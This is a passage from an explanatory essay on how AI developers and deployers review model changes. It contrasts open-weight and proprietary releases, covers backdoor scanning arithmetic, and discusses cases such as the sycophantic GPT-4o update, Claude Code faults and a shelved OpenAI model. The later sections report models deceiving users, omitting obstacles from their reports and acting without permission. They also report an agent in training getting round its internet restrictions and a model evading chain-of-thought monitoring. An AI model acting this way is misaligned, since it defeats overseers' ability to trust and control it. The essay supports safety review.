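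They give no formula, but invented figures show how the same model can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the limit is 60 points on an evaluation of dangerous ability, the model scores 45, and fine-tuning could add 7. The margin of error is 8 points for the hosted version but 12 for the open one, because nobody knows how well the open version's safeguards will last.

- hosted by the developer: 45 + 8 = 53, below the limit
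- published for download: 45 + 7 + 12 = 64, above the limit

The framework uses the result to place the model in one of three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a model in the green zone if the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first or offering the model only through a service. The developer should not release a model in the red zone until they have evaluated it again. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, other people have to limit the damage.

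Openness makes the most difference in the yellow zone. A proprietary developer can manage moderate risks with identity checks, filters and monitoring. Those controls stop working once the weights are public, so the developer must keep the weights private while it depends on these controls.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to test again after any material change to the training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release. A developer that makes a hosted model's weights downloadable would therefore need to run new tests, even if no parameter has changed. Their list omits quantisation and direct edits to the weights, although the framework includes both among the ways attackers might tamper with a model after release.

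The framework does not specify how large the wider margin should be. It calls for a single overall judgment that weighs the setting in which people will use the model, the likely attackers, the model's abilities and how well society could cope with the harm. It allows for different people reaching different conclusions about the same model. A developer who wants to publish could therefore follow every step and still choose a convenient answer, which is a good reason to have someone else check it.

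Others disagree about who has to prove what. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should be allowed to publish the weights of advanced models only when credible evidence shows that they can manage the risks. Buytaert would allow publication by default and let a government block a release only if there is clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, though he expected one eventually.

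The choice between these positions matters most when the evidence is poor, because they then lead to different decisions. For an ordinary model with limited abilities, waiting for proof of safety would give up a lot of benefit and prevent little harm. If a model might help someone cause mass casualties, delaying it by mistake would lose some months of use, but a mistaken release could not be undone. That favours asking the developer of such a model for evidence of safety, provided that someone has a serious reason to think it might be that dangerous.

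### Three changes and the decisions they call for

A hospital that downloads an 8-billion-parameter model needs to know whether the copy on its servers is safe to run. This differs from the problem Tse and colleagues address, because the hospital is not deciding whether to publish anything and the model is far from the frontier. Suppose the hospital must review three changes: an unexplained edit to ten neurons, a fine-tune for medical coding (assigning standard codes to the diagnoses and treatments in patients' notes, mostly for billing), and a quantised copy of a model it has already approved.

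| | Ten neurons | Medical coding | Quantised copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Nobody has made one | Codes are more accurate, with no bias towards overbilling and no large loss of refusals | Behaviour stays within stated limits of the original's |
| Evidence needed | A signed explanation from the publisher, a successful repeat of the edit, and tests with the neurons altered and restored | Hash of the base model, data and settings, errors in each direction, and safety tests in the deployed form | Hash of the original, conversion settings, a copy made by the reviewer, and paired safety tests |
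| Likely decision | Reject the file and run the signed original | Approve for coding only, with staff checking the codes | Approve this file for the tested software and settings |
| What would reverse it | The publisher confirms the edit, and the tests support its explanation | Overbilling in live use, or a new task or tool | A failed safety test, or a change of format, software or cache precision |

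The reviewer found the ten altered neurons by comparing the file with the publisher's signed weights. Working out what they do could take weeks, but the hospital doesn't need to know because it can download the signed original. The altered file has no known benefit over the original, so even a small chance of a backdoor is enough to reject it.

A clean result from a scanner should not change that decision. Take the invented scanner from the earlier example, which catches eight backdoors in nine and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models, and the same starting chance of 50 per cent. If the scanner finds nothing, the remaining chance is

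(0.5 × 0.11) ÷ (0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 10 per cent

One chance in ten is far too high for a model that can run commands on a hospital server. Only an explanation of the change would reverse the decision. For example, the publisher might sign the new version, say that it corrected a fault in how the model handled one error message, and describe how it made the edit. The reviewer could then repeat the edit on the original, check that the same parameters change in the same way, and test both versions on that error message. If the publisher is under suspicion, its explanation is much weaker evidence, and the signed original is no longer a safe substitute.

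The fine-tune for medical coding is fully documented and has an obvious benefit, so the reviewer has to determine whether it also does harm. Medical fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the reviewer has to measure them on several test sets. But the worst failures may concern the job itself, as they did in Seth and colleagues' loan model, and in medical coding the equivalent failure is overbilling.

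Suppose the new version chooses the right code for 95 per cent of 2,000 past notes, up from 92 per cent. Of its 100 errors, 70 assign a more expensive code than the notes support and 30 a cheaper one. If errors were equally likely in either direction, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times. The hospital's training data may come from a department that billed too much. Although the new version is more accurate, it is unfit for use until someone corrects this bias, because it would systematically overcharge patients or insurers.

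If the errors are balanced and the safety tests go well, the hospital can reasonably approve the model for coding, with staff checking the codes before they are sent. It should also test the model on notes that contain hostile instructions, since other people write some of the text that the model reads. The approval would lapse if the hospital wanted the same model to answer patients' questions or let it submit claims unsupervised. Retraining on next year's notes would produce a new checkpoint, which would need new tests.

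The external triggers would be little help here. The fine-tune is far below the EU's compute threshold, and US law does not count software for administrative work, such as billing, as a medical device, so the FDA's change plans do not apply. Privacy and billing laws still apply, but the hospital needs its own rule requiring a review of this change.

The reviewer should first check that the quantised copy matches one made from the approved model with the same software, settings and sample text. Even a matching copy needs safety tests, because good answers do not show that it still refuses the requests the approved model refused.

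The reviewer can work out roughly how many prompts are necessary. Suppose that the original and the copy respond differently to a share d of n prompts, and that these differences cancel out. With 95 per cent confidence, the true fall in the refusal rate is then no more than about

1.645 × √(d ÷ n)

If the two disagree on 10 per cent of prompts, 300 prompts are enough to rule out a fall of more than 3 points. To rule out a fall of more than 1 point, the hospital would need about 2,700. These are minimums, because a measured fall above zero would mean more prompts were needed. The hospital should choose the limit according to what the model does. Three points may be acceptable for a coding model that only staff can use, but not for a model that talks to patients.

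### Whether review is too slow

A developer that updates a model every week can't spend two weeks reviewing each update. A long review can also cause harm by leaving users exposed to a known security fault in the current version. Staff who find the process unbearable may start to describe large changes as small ones.

The usual reply is to match the effort to the possible consequences. Tse and colleagues apply this to releases, calling for the most intensive testing and outside audits when an open-weight model exceeds the best proprietary ones, standard tests when it is on a par with them, and simpler checks when it is well below them. After a change, they would repeat tests only for the affected parts. The FDA's plans also save time by having the maker and the regulator agree on the tests once and then use them for a series of updates.

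Matching the depth of review to the type of change can save a lot of work. If a company makes 50 changes a year and a full review takes ten working days, reviewing every change in full would take 500 days. If 40 are routine conversions that need an hour of automatic tests each, eight are fine-tunes that need a day each, and two need a full review, the total is about 33 days.

The company has to estimate the consequences of a change before the review that is supposed to reveal them. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations can miss the damage from small changes that seem harmless. A system that gives small changes the lightest review would approve the ten-neuron edit with little scrutiny. So would a system that looked only at the model's general abilities, as the framework's grades for releases do, because an 8-billion-parameter model is much less capable than frontier models.

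It is safer to set the level of review by what the model can access and whether the company can undo its actions, since both are known in advance. A model that drafts letters for a clerk can have a short review even after a large fine-tune, but one that runs commands on a server needs a thorough review even if only ten neurons have changed. Any difference that nobody can explain should automatically get the highest level of review. The company can also fully review a random sample of the changes it graded as minor. If one in 20 of them has a serious fault, the grading is wrong.

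When a fault needs urgent repair, a company that hosts its own model can release the new version to a few users, watch it closely and finish the review within days. It can also switch off the affected tool in the meantime. A developer who publishes weights can release a corrected version just as quickly, but cannot withdraw it if the correction introduces a worse fault. Releasing a fix quickly and reviewing it fully afterwards is therefore a reasonable plan only if the model is hosted rather than downloaded.

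## How open-weight and proprietary developers review changes

Before release, an open-weight developer can review a change just as thoroughly as a proprietary one. Both have the weights, the training data and the earlier checkpoints, and both can invite outside testers or decide not to ship. They differ in what they can do after release, because a proprietary developer still runs the model, while an open-weight developer has given away copies. A useful comparison covers who sees a change before it ships, who can stop it, what outsiders learn about it, and whether anyone can undo it.

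### An update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably more sycophantic than the old one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's updates of this kind involve new post-training, so this one changed the model's weights.

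Part of the post-training is reinforcement learning. OpenAI scores each response with several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and then makes high-scoring responses more likely. In simplified form,

total reward = Σ cᵢ × rᵢ

where rᵢ is a response's score on one signal and cᵢ is how much that signal counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Invented figures show how that could happen.

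| Response | Main signal | User ratings | Reward from main signal alone | Reward with 70% main signal, 30% ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The main signal still prefers the candid response, but training now favours the flattering one.

OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, as a reviewer should, but none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases.

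The tests it did run gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But an A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings is a poor check on a model trained to earn them, because if users reward flattery, the same bias affects both the training and the test.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

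When a tester has a vague bad feeling about a new version, the company could delay the launch until someone has turned the feeling into a test, though cancelling every such launch would be unreasonable. Here, for example, testers could have asked the old and new versions for an opinion on the same set of bad business plans and counted how often each version praised them.

OpenAI could at least reverse the change quickly, and users got the old model back within about five days of the first release. The rollout began on a Thursday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

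Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the later, longer one to a good report on a service outage.

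OpenAI's later documents suggest that it now publishes more about small updates. In 2025 it described its safety tests for "big new launches" in public safety reports called system cards. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a system card for an incremental update, with sections on jailbreaks, mental health and deceptive behaviour towards users.

### Three faults around the model

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at programming, and many suspected the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code, its programming tool. The changes also affected two related products.

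| Change | In effect | Models affected | What happened in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to make responses faster | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Reviews and tests missed it because it affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
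| A system prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Several weeks of tests showed no loss, but a broader set later showed a 3 per cent drop |

None of these changes required new weights, and the weights of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 very likely stayed the same, though Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly. It does say that its API and the systems that run the models were unaffected. If the API and Claude Code used the same checkpoints, a change to the weights would have affected both. Anthropic also fixed all three problems without retraining a model. Outside readers reached the same conclusion. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes "product-layer changes", and Willison (2026) writes that the models "were not to blame". Users who moved to Opus 4.7 on 16 April got different weights, but Anthropic had announced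 that as a new model.

The deleted reasoning shows that bugs in the software around a model can make it behave worse even when the checkpoint hasn't changed. When Claude works on a program, its earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so it can refer back to the reasons for each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after a long break, but the bug cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

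The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, as well as automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Once Anthropic began investigating, it took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. An unrelated change to how the tool displayed Claude's thinking had hidden the bug in most command-line sessions. Too few of Anthropic's staff were using the exact public version of the tool, and the company has promised to change that. A hospital has the same problem if it tests a model at one precision and deploys it at another.

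For system prompt changes, Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model and to remove lines one at a time to see what each one does. If a change might make a model less intelligent, the company will also observe the change for longer and release it gradually.

Outsiders learned all this on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change took effect. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses the company of having "silently degraded" its product and argues that developers need information while a problem is happening. The criticism is fair for two of the three changes, but "silently" is too strong for the change in reasoning effort, which Anthropic explained in a message inside Claude Code. During those weeks, customers had no good way to tell whether Anthropic had changed the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or only the software around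 them.

### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the details to the Wall Street Journal. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

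Jain described the decision as a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had made progress on "model laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. A more persistent model finishes more of its work but may also keep going when it should stop and ask. A review that measured only completed tasks would have counted the added persistence as an improvement.

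This decision fits what OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o update, in that deception and unreliable reporting were enough to stop a launch. The promise may not have caused the decision, since OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny at the time. On 20 September, an agent in training had got round restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but the incident shows that a model can cause trouble before anyone decides whether to release it.

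Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out the same day and includes a section on "blocker deception". The blogger TheZvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found the new model easier to jailbreak and adjusted which high-risk requests it would refuse.

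OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because it reported its work inaccurately, then released GPT-6.2, which was worse than the existing model, GPT-6 Astra, in a similar respect. There may be a good explanation, since failing to mention an obstacle can be less serious than giving a false account of an action, and GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 at staying within its authority. But the comparisons for GPT-6.2 are with GPT-6 Astra, and the press accounts of GPT-6.1 give no scores. An outsider can't tell from them how far GPT-6.1 fell short of OpenAI's standard for release, or whether GPT-6.2 had to meet the same standard.

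Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. The release of GPT-6.2 strengthens his argument. A company that sets its own standard can also decide what counts as meeting it, and it has commercial reasons to be lenient. Bloomberg notes that when OpenAI launched the new model, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and its rival Anthropic was about to go public.

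Outside testers can report a problem without being able to prevent a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and by Apollo Research. OpenAI released the model even though AISI found, according to Mint, that it was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in a simulation.

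### What open-weight developers publish about their reviews

OpenAI has also released open-weight models, and it was openly more cautious about them. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that on 12 July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed for the second time the model later published as gpt-oss. He wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him as saying, "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back." Less than three months earlier, OpenAI had launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. It could reverse that update in a day, which limited the harm from a mistake, whereas the review before release was its only chance to stop gpt-oss.

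Other open-weight developers have published very different amounts about their reviews:

- **Meta**'s 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes trials with volunteers to find out whether the model would help people carry out cyberattacks or plan chemical and biological ones.
- **Moonshot**, a Chinese company, included automated red-teaming in its 2025 report on Kimi K2 and compared the results with those of DeepSeek and Qwen models.
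- **Alibaba** published Qwen3Guard in 2025, a set of models that other developers can use to screen prompts and answers.
- **Mistral** warned in the 2023 documentation for Mistral 7B Instruct that the model had no moderation mechanisms.

All of these developers have since released newer models, so the examples show how much practice has varied, not what each company does today. Mistral warned that its model had almost no protection, which was useful because companies that read the warning knew they had to add their own.

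DeepSeek's R1 shows why it matters which system a developer tested. DeepSeek made the weights available for download in January 2025. Eight months later, in September, an article in *Nature* added a safety assessment, in which DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It rated the model safer when combined with a "risk control system", which screens conversations in DeepSeek's own service. Someone who downloads R1 gets the model without this screening and has to supply their own.

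Government evaluators also often test open-weight models after release. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, reported on three DeepSeek models. The most secure of the three, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

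A company choosing a model should take that gap seriously, but it isn't evidence that open weights make a model easier to jailbreak, because CAISI's American models included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. CAISI is also part of a government that regards DeepSeek as a foreign competitor. Since anyone can download R1-0528, other researchers can repeat the tests and check whether CAISI treated it fairly. They can't do this for a proprietary model if its provider has since changed or withdrawn it.

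The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes much more with its Olmo models, including many intermediate checkpoints, the training data and the code. If a reviewer finds that the final model flatters its users, they can test earlier checkpoints to find out when the flattery began, then look at the data used in that stage. With GPT-4o, only OpenAI could do this. Openness of this kind makes a fault easier to explain, and perhaps to avoid in the next model, but it doesn't give outsiders any power to stop a release. Ai2 still decides for itself when a model is ready, and most outsiders can begin their review only once it has published the files.

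Z.AI has at least proposed a procedure in public, having helped to write the framework for open-weight releases that calls for a wider margin of safety. But a framework only sets out what developers ought to do. To judge a particular release, a reviewer needs the results for that checkpoint and some evidence that a bad result could have stopped the release.

### Control after release

A proprietary developer can keep reviewing a model while people use it. OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o problem within days from user feedback and other signals. Anthropic found its bugs partly because users sent in specific examples. The developer of a downloaded model gets much less of this information because the conversations take place on other people's computers. A hospital that sees its model behave strangely may never tell the developer.

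Proprietary developers can also monitor for misuse. This is an important reason to keep dangerous models behind a service, but it depends on the monitoring working. Many monitoring systems check a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. TheZvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that does so may behave better in tests than in real use. Both findings make review before release harder, and evasion of monitoring also makes it harder to catch, after release, what the review missed.

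The developer of an open-weight model can't stop other people from removing its safeguards. Harabor and colleagues reported that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have names indicating that someone has altered them to remove refusals. The count is rough because it misses altered models with ordinary names and may count several formats of the same model separately. A model's name also doesn't prove that the alteration worked. Even so, there are far too many of these models for the original developers to pursue.

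If OpenAI had published the sycophantic GPT-4o as an open-weight model, a company that had kept the previous version could have switched back without waiting for OpenAI to acknowledge the problem. A cautious company might never have installed the update. But people who liked the flattery could have kept that version for good, and some businesses would have kept serving it to customers because nobody there had heard about the problem. Because OpenAI controlled the model centrally, it exposed most of its users to the fault within two days and removed it for all of them a few days later.

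### Fixed copies and unannounced changes

For many organisations, the best reason to download a model's weights is that the model stays the same. A hospital can test a checkpoint, record its hash and run that file for years. If staff start to complain, the hospital can rule out a change to the weights within a few minutes by comparing the file's hash with the recorded one. When Claude Code's users complained, they had to wait for Anthropic to investigate.

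Some providers let developers request a dated version of a proprietary model. A bank that does this should not be affected by an update like the one to GPT-4o until the provider retires that version. But the bank has no file to hash, so it has to trust that the provider is still running the same weights with the same software and precision.

An outsider can look for unannounced changes by running the same tasks regularly and comparing the results. Small declines are hard to detect this way. If the old and new versions get different results on a share d of the tasks, the number of tasks needed to notice a fall of δ in the success rate is about

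n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d ÷ δ²

The figure 1.645 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real fall. If the success rate fell by 3 percentage points and the two versions got different results on 20 per cent of tasks, the customer would need about 1,400 tasks. A customer who ran the comparison every day would get one or two false alarms a month. Ordinary test prompts, however many, would not have revealed the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, because it appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

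A fixed checkpoint does not guarantee fixed behaviour either. The hospital can cause problems like Anthropic's by changing the system prompt or the software that manages long conversations. If it pays another company to host an open-weight model, that company can change the precision or the prompt without telling the hospital, just as a proprietary provider can. With an open-weight model, though, the hospital can run the published weights itself on a sample of prompts and compare the answers.

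Keeping an old version also means keeping its faults. A provider that discovers a new jailbreak can often protect all its customers at once, while the hospital has to learn about the problem, find a corrected version, review it and install it. An unchanging copy suits a narrow, well-tested job such as medical coding. Using one to talk to the public is riskier, unless someone at the hospital is responsible for keeping up with the new ways attackers find to misuse it.

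### What the public record leaves out

These episodes don't show that proprietary developers make more mistakes, or that they are more honest about them. We know about the GPT-4o update and the Claude Code faults because many users noticed them and the companies then published explanations. We know about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI talked to a newspaper. A fault that affected few people, or that made a model wrong in ways its users couldn't see, might never have become public.

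Outsiders can look for flaws in open-weight models without asking anyone's permission. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 that were supposed to have forgotten dangerous knowledge and found that many had kept it. Outsiders would have a much harder time discovering the same mistake by a proprietary developer. If open-weight models have more known flaws, the reason may therefore be only that more people were able to examine them.

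A lack of published reviews is also weak evidence that a developer did none. This applies to the nine model families in Casper and colleagues' survey whose documentation reported no tampering tests. A buyer can ask a developer which checkpoint it tested, with which safeguards, and whether a bad result has ever stopped a release. If the developer won't answer, it may still have run tests, but the buyer has no reason to rely on them.

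The table sets out the usual position for each kind of developer.

| Question | Proprietary model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees a change before it ships? | Staff, and any outside testers or trial users the developer chooses | Staff, and any outside testers the developer chooses |
| Who can stop it? | The developer, before or after release | The developer before release; afterwards, each user or host decides only for its own copies |
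| What do outsiders learn? | What the developer publishes, and what they can find out by using the service | What the developer publishes, and what they can find in the weights; with Olmo, also the training data and earlier checkpoints |
| Can anyone undo it? | The developer can restore the old version for everyone, but users can't do so unless the provider still offers it | Users who kept the old version can go back to it at once, but nobody can withdraw the copies that others hold |
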